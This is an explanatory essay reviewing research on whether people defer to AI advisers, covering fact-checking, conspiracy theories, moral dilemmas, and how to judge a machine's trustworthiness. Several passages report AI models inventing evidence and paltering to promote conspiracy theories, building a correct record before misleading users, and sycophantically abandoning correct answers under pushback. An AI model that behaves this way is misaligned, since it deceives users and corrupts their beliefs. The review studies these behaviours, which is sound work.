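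The researchers suggest ways for doctors to limit the damage. Cheng Chen, the first author, says a doctor could mention that one of her tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring. This might protect her reputation, but partly by making the disagreement less obvious to a patient who may want to know about it. S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State suggests explaining why the AI might disagree. For example, most of its data may have come from white Western patients, and this patient is different. That seems better if the explanation is true, because it gives the patient something to weigh.

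Ruth could easily be in the doctor's position. If parents ask a chatbot about her advice that their struggling child repeat a year, and it answers that repeating does no good, the study suggests they may think less of her, not of the chatbot, especially if they believe machines are more objective than teachers.

People on X often bring an AI into a dispute by tagging Grok in a reply to someone's post and asking whether the post is true. Grok answers publicly. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 such exchanges on all subjects from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies to existing posts. Users wanted Grok to verify a claim in 17.8% of requests, and to debate something or supply arguments in another 12.5%. Grok's answers usually reached small audiences, so an answer may embarrass a post's author without many others seeing it.

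In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. If most people ask because they doubt a post, Grok told about half of them that their doubts were mistaken. But some users have no real doubt and tag Grok just to mock the person who posted. A language model classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

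These doubters might not learn from anyone else that they were wrong. X's Community Notes system lets users write notes about other people's posts, but it never displays a note saying that a post is accurate. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's collection, and X showed none of them under the posts.

Grok's accuracy is hard to judge from the available comparisons. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. An earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%), but that may only mean the posts were hard to judge. Wack and Warren also had a model from another company, Perplexity, check a sample of the newer verdicts. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with about 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts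 and 80% of its "false" ones. This is encouraging, although different models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

Nobody recorded whether the people who asked Grok believed its answers. They often had little to judge by except the answer itself, since Grok named or linked to a source in only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren studied. As far as the records show, few users argued with Grok. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of users had asked it something only once.

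### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation may be that the Court ruled on a question many people saw as moral, while most of the AI studies concerned facts. If Skitka's findings carry over to machines, people will probably resist an AI more over a moral conviction than over tax cuts or a news headline. That may be partly reasonable, because an AI can cite evidence about tax revenue that you haven't seen, but you may already know everything relevant to a quarrel with your sister. It is also hard to establish that any machine has a good record on moral questions.

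But none of the AI studies tested this directly. To do so, researchers would have to measure people's moral convictions about an issue, as Skitka did, and then have the same AI contradict people with and without them. Researchers can't tell from the issue alone who has a moral conviction. Two people may both believe that immigrants take citizens' jobs, one as a matter of economics and the other as part of a moral view about what a country owes its citizens. Skitka and colleagues also report that the stronger people's moral convictions are, the more they tend to regard them as objective facts, so someone might describe a moral conviction as a factual belief.

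DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest to testing whether moral conviction plays a special role. They asked participants whether their identity as a Democrat or Republican was connected to their core moral beliefs, and combined the answers with two questions about hostility to the other party. People who scored high on this measure did not respond significantly differently to the warnings. This is weak evidence against a special role for moral conviction, because a person can connect being a Democrat to their core moral beliefs and still have no moral feelings about trade deficits.

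The length of the exchange probably matters too. Participants in the economics experiment could raise objections and get answers from ChatGPT, which people could not do with the Supreme Court. Those who had read the stronger warning argued with ChatGPT more but still moved by 0.86 points. Long conversations have also weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Yet in the headline experiments, a single exchange moved trust by about a point on a five-point scale. A short answer may be enough to change someone's mind about a claim they have just encountered, while changing a conviction may take a conversation. None of these experiments tested this by comparing a bare verdict with a conversation about the same belief.

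Finally, the studies measured different things. Skitka asked about the Court's legitimacy, and the Penn State team asked what patients thought of their doctor. The study by He and colleagues measured trust in headlines, and DiGiuseppe and Robison measured agreement with a belief. A machine can lose people's trust and still change their minds. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, students had less trust in the chatbot that always disagreed than in the other two, but they changed their position most often after talking to it. They often said it reasoned well, and tended to call the agreeable chatbot friendly and kind.

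The students were right to distrust the chatbot that always disagreed, because it would have opposed them whatever they said. They could learn something only from its arguments. The chatbot that always agreed had also had its position fixed in advance, but students trusted it more. So if Ruth's colleagues said they distrusted a machine that contradicted them, it might still have changed their minds. If they said they trusted a machine, that might only mean it had agreed with them.

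Low trust may still matter later, when people decide whether to ask again. Experimenters can pay people to listen to a machine that disagrees with them, but outside an experiment people can close the window or choose another machine. When He and colleagues let participants pick their own fact-checker, 89% of liberals picked the left-wing chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-wing one. Renault and colleagues found a similar division on X, where the people who asked Grok to check facts leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity's chatbot leaned Democratic. A warning that reduces persuasion by 28% in one conversation could have a much larger effect if it also leads people to take their next question to a machine they expect to agree with them.

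## Whether AI changes minds by its reasons or by its standing

Suppose Ruth changes her mind after the machine contradicts her. She may have been persuaded by its point that her forty pupils had no comparison group, or she may just have thought that a system like that is probably right. If the machine turned out to be worthless, she would still have a reason for her new belief only in the first case.

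Changing someone's mind with good reasons is easier to defend, because the person can judge the reasons for herself. But relying on a source's standing, meaning what people take the source to be, can also be sensible. Preemptionists think Ruth should rely on the machine's standing if its record is good enough. The danger is that people will give standing to a machine that hasn't earned it.

### What each explanation predicts

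Researchers can try to separate the two by changing one part of an exchange and keeping the rest the same.

| Change | If reasons persuade people | If standing persuades people |
|---|---|---|
| Say that a human wrote the same words | No difference | A difference, if people rank humans and AI differently |
| Show people beforehand that the source gives bad advice | Little difference | Much less persuasion |
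| Keep the verdict but remove the reasons | Much less persuasion | Little difference |
| Replace good reasons with absurd ones | Much less persuasion | Less persuasion only if the absurdity discredits the source |

Tests that swap the labels "AI" and "human expert" can fail to detect deference. If people think equally well of both, the swap will make no difference even if they are deferring to both.

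People also have to take many reasons on trust. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) gives examples of what an AI told people who believed in conspiracy theories. One was that if the moon landing were faked, thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over fifty years, and anyone can judge how likely that is. Another was that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out, which most people would have to look up or take the AI's word for. So an experiment could show that facts persuade people without showing that those people judged the facts for themselves.

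### Conspiracy theories and evidence

In 2024 the same three researchers published two experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4, now a very old model. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not significantly recovered two months later. Many accounts of conspiracy theories had suggested that a short exchange of evidence couldn't do this, because people hold such beliefs for reasons other than accuracy. But the researchers had told participants they would talk to a neutral AI, so perhaps people were deferring to it.

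*Just the Facts* varied one feature of the original conversation at a time. In its first experiment, 1,290 Americans rated their confidence in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4, and then rated it again. Their confidence before the conversation averaged about 82.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
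| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI has instructions to be brief | 13.8 |
| AI has instructions not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change, which removed the evidence, clearly weakened the effect. The AI still said that the theory was false, and it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, often asking people to think of those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. This version moved people about a third as far as the original conversation did, so the AI's verdict alone can't explain most of the effect.

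The experiment could reliably detect a difference only if a change removed more than half of the original effect, so it could miss smaller influences. Telling people what the AI was trying to do might really have reduced the AI's effect by a point or two.

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth mattered. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's theory, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A conversation may add something, but a single message was enough to change people's minds.

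These beliefs were closer to convictions than most beliefs in the AI studies described so far. Among participants in the first experiment who said their theory was very or extremely important to how they saw the world, belief still fell by 8 points on average, excluding the version without evidence.

Some evidence also suggests that standing matters. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about two more points of belief change. People whose trust was well below average still moved by almost 11 points, so trust wasn't necessary. But two people at opposite ends of the scale would differ by about 13 points, which is as large as the average effect. The researchers measured trust rather than assigning it at random, so people who trust AI may also differ in other ways that make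 them easier to persuade.

Among participants whose belief had fallen, far more credited evidence and logic than the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But most of the facts were ones people have to take on trust. Specific factual claims, like the one about the flag, made up 47% of GPT-4's assertions in the first experiment, and logical points, like the one about keeping a secret, made up only 4%. For GPT-5.2 the shares were 37% and 16%.

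In a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, participants who thought the AI was a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as those who knew it was an AI. The effect therefore didn't depend on any special respect for machines, but deference could still explain it, because people may defer to a human expert just as readily.

### When few facts are available

If the effect depends on facts, it should shrink when few are known. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments within days of major events. The first, with 472 participants, followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042, followed the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed their suspicion with an AI that argued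 against it, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to an AI about something else.

Compared with the unrelated chat, the conversation about the event lowered belief by about 7 points in both experiments, roughly half of GPT-5.2's effect on older theories. The list of facts lowered belief by about one point, so facts did little unless the AI connected them to what the person thought.

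Almost nothing was known about the motives of Trump's attacker, so the AI relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much was unknown, asked people to reflect, and recommended credible sources. People don't have to trust an AI to see that missing information isn't evidence of a plot. These results are therefore better evidence that people respond to reasoning than the results on older theories are, since the AI had far more facts to offer about those.

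The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, a second gunman was found near Trump. People who had discussed the first attempt with the AI were less likely than other participants to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 872 returning participants about an attack on a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation had no measurable effect on whether they suspected a conspiracy behind that attack, but it slightly lowered their belief in conspiracies in general.

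### Arguing for the conspiracy

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI that persuades people with facts does worse when it argues for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports their four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for it or against it. The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and an automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in them as false. In these three experiments, belief changed as follows on a 100-point scale.

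| Model | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading the theories as at correcting them. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior. The standard model invented evidence for this, and the participant ended the conversation 99% sure. A second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, lowered their certainty to 10%.

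In the first experiment, participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it misled them by arguing for the theory than when it argued against it, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. This may be because the AI was supporting an idea they already found plausible.

Telling the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by almost two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to argue against a theory. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI didn't do so, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. It often began setting out the facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it did promote the theory, it was still about two-thirds as persuasive as before, although only 6% of its checkable claims were now clearly false.

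It managed this partly by paltering, the researchers' term for misleading people with true statements. An AI could do the same to Ruth by telling her, accurately, that most pupils who repeat a year do better the second time they study the material, without mentioning that almost any child would. She could check that every sentence was true and still be misled.

The fourth experiment compared models current in early 2026 that have since been replaced. When told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory anyway, and belief fell by 14 points. Fact-checks classed 41% of Claude's claims supporting the theories as false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, so the models that made more false claims were not more persuasive.

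People respond to the content of what an AI tells them, but during a conversation they can't easily tell whether that content is true. They rely on the AI for the facts even if they judge for themselves what the facts imply. Participants who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, which fits this explanation.

If a machine can argue equally well for either side, its convincing arguments are weaker evidence than they feel. Ruth learns little from hearing a good case for one side unless she knows that nobody told the machine which side to take.

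True conclusions did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Correcting the false claims afterwards left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would post in its favor by 24 percentage points, while arguing for one raised that share by 9 points at most. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe.

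### Moral recommendations without reasons

The results for moral advice are different. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds that they could get $300 for it online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. GPT-4o wrote all the advice.

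One experiment tested whether the named source of advice changes its influence. The researchers gave 189 people four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 14 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. This gap did not differ significantly between the two named sources, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT.

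Another experiment tested whether the quality of a chatbot's past advice affects how much its later advice sways people. The 490 participants answered a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them useful answers and the rest useless ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma, either selfish or generous, and they answered it again.

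People had noticed the difference in quality, rating the good version at 38 and the bad one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet they followed both to about the same extent. Selfish and generous advice pushed people's answers about 24 points apart after the good version and 29 points apart after the bad one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One sensible answer also raised the bad version's rating to about zero.

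The last experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation, which was always the selfish option. Some participants read ordinary arguments for it, such as what they could do with the extra $100. Others read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length the same. A third group read that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favored the higher price.

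In the experiment, advice with good reasons was not detectably more persuasive than advice without reasons. The bare recommendation moved people 7 points towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons moved them 7 points away from it, but the researchers hadn't predicted this, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. In 2026, Krügel and colleagues similarly found that adding a short justification to advice on a life-and-death dilemma made no difference.

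Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and defer to it if it "seems good enough". This fits neither column of the table of predictions. Participants ignored the adviser's record, which is what gives a source standing, and they gained nothing measurable from its reasons. Preemptionists would not approve of deferring to a source just because its latest answer looks sensible.

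I would be wrong to treat the result as proof that reasons never matter. 

Going by the averages, good reasons moved people by about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation did. That gap could be chance or a real effect too small for the experiment to detect. Reasons may add more when they tell people something new, and the dilemma itself contained most of what mattered. Anyone could see that $300 is more than $200 and that the uncle had a promise, whereas few people know about the rod in the Apollo flag. But participants did say that the good reasons raised more points they hadn't considered, which counts against this explanation.

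They also said that the good reasons had made them rethink their answers more than the bare recommendation had, though their answers moved about as much in both cases. People evidently aren't reliable judges of what changed their minds. That weakens the evidence from the conspiracy experiments, where participants said the facts had persuaded them.

A verdict without reasons seems to have a modest effect in both settings, moving people by about 4 points on conspiracy theories and 7 on the laptop dilemma and others like it. Few people have firm convictions about selling a laptop, and some participants may have moved the slider slightly just because they saw a recommendation.

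### Moral changes that last

Small shifts matter more if they last. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, and the other argued for whatever produced the best overall result. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

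Each chatbot moved people towards its own way of thinking, with only between two and three exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks later, the shift towards rules had faded somewhat but not disappeared, and the shift towards good results had not significantly faded. But participants faced the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers instead of acquiring a new moral outlook.

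In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues looked for effects on political opinions. People who talked to the rule-based chatbot relied more on moral rules, and this was associated with less support for new policies as different as abortion rights and compulsory vaccination. The other chatbot had no such effect. This analysis examines one way the chatbot might change people's political opinions, but it doesn't show how much their support for each policy changed overall.

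Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also found shifts that lasted two weeks, but they had only 53 participants, 47 of whom returned for the follow-up. People rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Harsh ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but only 26 people contributed to that result.

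The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway. Teng and colleagues report extra analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. But ratings of their comparison scenarios started near the middle, where they had little room to drift, so a larger study should test the finding again.

Neither experiment shows whether the chatbots' arguments or their standing caused the change. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) offer a clue in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. They asked 130 people in Japan whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. ChatGPT then argued against each person's answer. Afterward, 32% changed their answer about the switch and 37% changed their answer about the footbridge.

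People who had low confidence in their original answer were more likely to switch, but general trust in AI did not predict switching. This pattern fits people weighing the arguments, but it also fits people being unsure and willing to take any plausible suggestion. No group answered twice without hearing from ChatGPT, so some people might have changed their answers anyway. The finding about confidence matters most for someone with a moral conviction, because people who were sure of their answers were less likely to switch.

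### Disliking the adviser and taking the advice

Before chatbots were common, psychologists disagreed about whether people trust algorithms too little. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's and avoided the algorithm after seeing it make one, a pattern they called "algorithm aversion". In 2019 Logg and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Both findings concern how people treat a source, and later researchers often asked people which source they liked or trusted.

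People's ratings of an adviser's reliability are a poor guide to how much the advice influences them. Participants who rated a philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT followed both equally. Musso makes the same distinction in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, where he argues that people may prefer human advisers without necessarily using an AI's advice less.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an online experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had a smaller effect.

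Some participants learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice. That should have lowered its standing, yet it was just as influential. Warnings about political bias did make ChatGPT less persuasive in the economics experiment, but hardly anyone has a prior opinion to defend about a virtual index fund.

Standing seems to matter in some real financial decisions. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give customers investment advice from either an AI alone or an AI and a human together. According to HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), human involvement made the advice more persuasive because people took comfort in having a person involved. Bank customers have more to lose than people choosing between imaginary funds, and may care more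 about who is advising them.

People can also like an AI's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

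The AI's behavior probably explains much of this. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. It endorsed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone. The experiment therefore shows that people thought highly of an adviser that usually agreed with them, but not whether they would have given more if the AI had recommended giving it all.

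## How people can tell when a machine has earned trust

An adviser that endorses most people's plans will seem trustworthy to most people, so Ruth needs better evidence than her own impression of the machine. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked what evidence a layperson could use to choose between two experts who disagree. Scientists can judge one another by what they know about the subject, but a layperson either has no opinions about it or doesn't trust the ones she has.

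One of Goldman's examples suggests this isn't hopeless. You are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, and you believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded and facing the other way. You can no longer check the cars he described, but you have an excellent reason to stop believing him. A user who notices that a chatbot never opened the study it is summarizing has the same kind of reason to stop believing the summary.

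Ruth knows something about teaching, but she can't fairly judge the machine by the belief it denies, so on that question she is in much the same position as Goldman's layperson.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman considers the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, appraisals by people qualified to assess them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

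A layperson often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while another avoids them, which Goldman counts as indirect evidence of expertise. This works fairly well with people because someone who doesn't know a subject usually gets stuck. A chatbot can nearly always give a fluent answer to an objection, whichever side it is told to defend.

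Goldman also warns against simply counting how many experts agree. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. Chatbots have a similar problem, since even models from different companies share many mistakes. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that opinions must be independent to add anything. That seems right about chatbots. A second model may well repeat a common misconception that it learned from the same texts, but it is much less likely to invent the same nonexistent study. Its agreement therefore helps rule out invented studies but does very little to rule out common misconceptions.

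A doctor's license shows that other doctors have examined her. A model's nearest equivalent is a set of test scores, often published by the company that made it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", that academic tests measure narrow things such as how often a model refuses to answer, and that regulators rarely know enough to design better ones. It proposes writing down how human experts reason about quality and having AI judges apply those standards. In a first trial on AI news reporting, the AI judges matched the experts' consensus on the quality of sources and the neutrality of answers. Their ratings would be closer to a medical license than a company's own scores are, although a neutral report with good sources can still be wrong.

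When judging whether to trust a machine, interests matter just as they do with a doctor paid by a drug company. A chatbot may favor its owner's interests. It may also tend to please whoever is using it, so Ruth has more reason to suspect an answer she likes than one she doesn't.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because she can often check a prediction that she lacks the expertise to make. For example, only an astronomer can predict the date of an eclipse many years ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens that day. Ruth compiled her machine's record by asking it questions whose answers she could find out later. Most people instead form an impression of a chatbot just by using it.

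### A record without an answer key

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn how reliable an AI is by using it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in part of the fourth. Newer models have since replaced both.

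The researchers told the AI which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. For each participant, it defended the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. However often it was correct, it agreed with the participant in two of those conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table gives the share who adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

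| Experiment | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: answers revealed | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: answers not revealed | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: answers revealed | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: answers not revealed | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI adviser, answers revealed | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human adviser, answers revealed | 51% | 45% | not tested |

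The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended on questions participants were very unsure about. The third, with 420 students, ended on the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, about 95% on average. The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer on that question, even if it had been right until then. The table leaves out students in this experiment who saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but people again learned to ignore bad ones only if they saw the correct answers.

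When participants saw the answers, the AI's record made a large difference. A human adviser's record made no clear difference, perhaps because the human advisers often couldn't explain even correct answers convincingly. When participants didn't see the answers, the AI's record made no difference that the researchers could detect. (The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the adviser that was always wrong.)

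This is more reasonable than it looks, because an adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong each contradicted two answers that participants were sure of and supported two others. Without the correct answers, people could tell the two advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments, which they did to some extent. In the third experiment's earlier conversations, among people who never saw the answers, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it defended the truth and 48% when it defended a falsehood.

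But people who had rejected the AI's false arguments didn't become more suspicious of the AI itself. In the second experiment, students whose adviser was always wrong followed it as readily as students whose adviser was always right. Yet when the researchers asked them afterwards how often their adviser had been wrong, those with the bad adviser gave higher estimates. The simulated believers described earlier made the opposite mistake, losing trust in a source each time it contradicted them until it could no longer correct them.

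The 67% in the third experiment is troubling for a different reason. These participants had watched the AI get four out of four answers right, and then it talked them out of a correct answer they were almost certain of. Following it was still a reasonable policy, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence, across all the experiments' questions, were wrong. A participant who knew this would start with a 55% chance of being right. A standard rule for short records adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so four out of four counts as about 83% reliability. When an adviser that reliable disagrees with her, her chance of being right drops to about 20%. If she had started from 95%, it would have dropped to about 79%, and she would have kept her answer.

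Her policy failed because the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right four times and then wrong. A dishonest machine could likewise answer correctly where people can check and mislead them where they can't. Participants would have been poor at noticing, since those who knew that an adviser kept giving wrong answers thought it was about as likely to be making honest errors as to have been told to mislead them.

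Participants trusted the AI before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults received advice, and in the first conversation the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is then lost, rather than being earned over time.

The conversations were short and took place in a single sitting, and nobody was paid to answer correctly. Few people are attached to their views on probability puzzles, and the researchers doubt that the results carry over to politics or ethics. People might be quicker to distrust a machine that contradicted one of their convictions, though that wouldn't make them better at telling a good machine from a bad one.

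The argument for deferring to a more reliable machine depends on your knowing that it is more reliable. Ruth knows this about education research because she looked up the answers. Someone who had asked the same machine a thousand questions without looking anything up might feel just as sure of it, with almost no evidence. Ruth can't check the machine this way on her other question, about what a school owes to parents, because there are no answers to look up.

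### Warmth, shared values and agreement

People who don't know a machine's track record often judge it by how it comes across. Researchers led by Maggie Liao told 477 participants that they were helping to test an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the same kind of falsehood more credible when the assistant was more conversational (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

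The study also tested ways to prompt people to check the assistant's answers. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not lower trust by itself. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to see whether evidence supported the answer. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so, and they may have been more suspicious to begin with, although one version of the assistant required everyone to click. Because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them doubt every answer.

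Shared values are a subtler sign. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. If a participant put family first, the first chatbot advised her to keep the time because being present matters. The second gave the same advice, but because it would leave her free for a bigger job later. The third advised her to take the promotion because the money would help her care for her children.

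When asked which chatbot they would consult, participants most often chose the third kind (40% of choices), which appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. So people don't simply pick the adviser that supports what they already planned to do. That is encouraging, and it makes some sense, because an adviser that cares about the same things but reaches a different conclusion may have noticed something you missed. When participants considered letting a chatbot act for them, this preference weakened, and 38% wanted no chatbot at all.

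The study measured which adviser people preferred, not which gave better advice. To produce the replies, Park and colleagues had a language model justify each of the two decisions by each of the two competing values, and it could do all four. If a machine can use your values to defend any decision, its appeal to them is little evidence that the decision is right. The same appeal from a friend would be stronger evidence, because a friend can't change her values to suit whoever she is talking to.

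### Machines that give way

Agreement is the most misleading sign of trustworthiness, because a machine may agree with you only after you have objected. In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published a report on how well AI models handle climate science. The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model gave way. Some endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

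*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement. If the models abandoned about a third of their correct answers overall, then they abandoned roughly a quarter of all their correct answers at the first objection, before the user had offered any evidence.

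Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, found that models gave in to users much less often, at least on some questions. They put 200 questions to eight models from eight developers, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. After each answer, a scripted user pushed a different answer three times. If the question had a correct answer, the user's answer was always wrong. By the end, the models had adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7% of conversations about hard logic puzzles. When the user wanted support for a personal choice, which has no correct answer, the models gave that support 77% of the time.

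Part of the difference between the studies may come from the kind of pressure they applied. Yang's scripted users repeated themselves, appealed to authority or popularity, or expressed joy or despair, but they didn't forge data. A model that ignored new evidence would also be a bad adviser. But forged data can't explain the climate answers that changed at the first objection. Those questions may have been harder to check than Yang's simplest facts, and the two teams tested different sets of models.

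Yang's results on puzzles also help explain why models concede. The researchers sorted the hard puzzles by whether a model could solve them without pressure. Models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% about puzzles they could. The researchers retested two of the models with reasoning set to maximum, and neither conceded on any reasoning question.

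So if Ruth says only "I don't think that's right" and the machine withdraws its answer, she shouldn't take this as support for her view. It more likely means the machine never had a firm basis for the answer. Besides leaving her opinion out of what she asks, she can turn on extended reasoning, as Yang and colleagues advise, if the question has steps the machine can check.

### When checking replaces trust

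Sometimes nobody needs to know whether a machine is sycophantic, honest or even usually right. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. For many of these problems, programmers use methods that guarantee a result within a certain fraction of the best one. The proof implies that even a slightly better guarantee would often be as hard to achieve as an exact solution.

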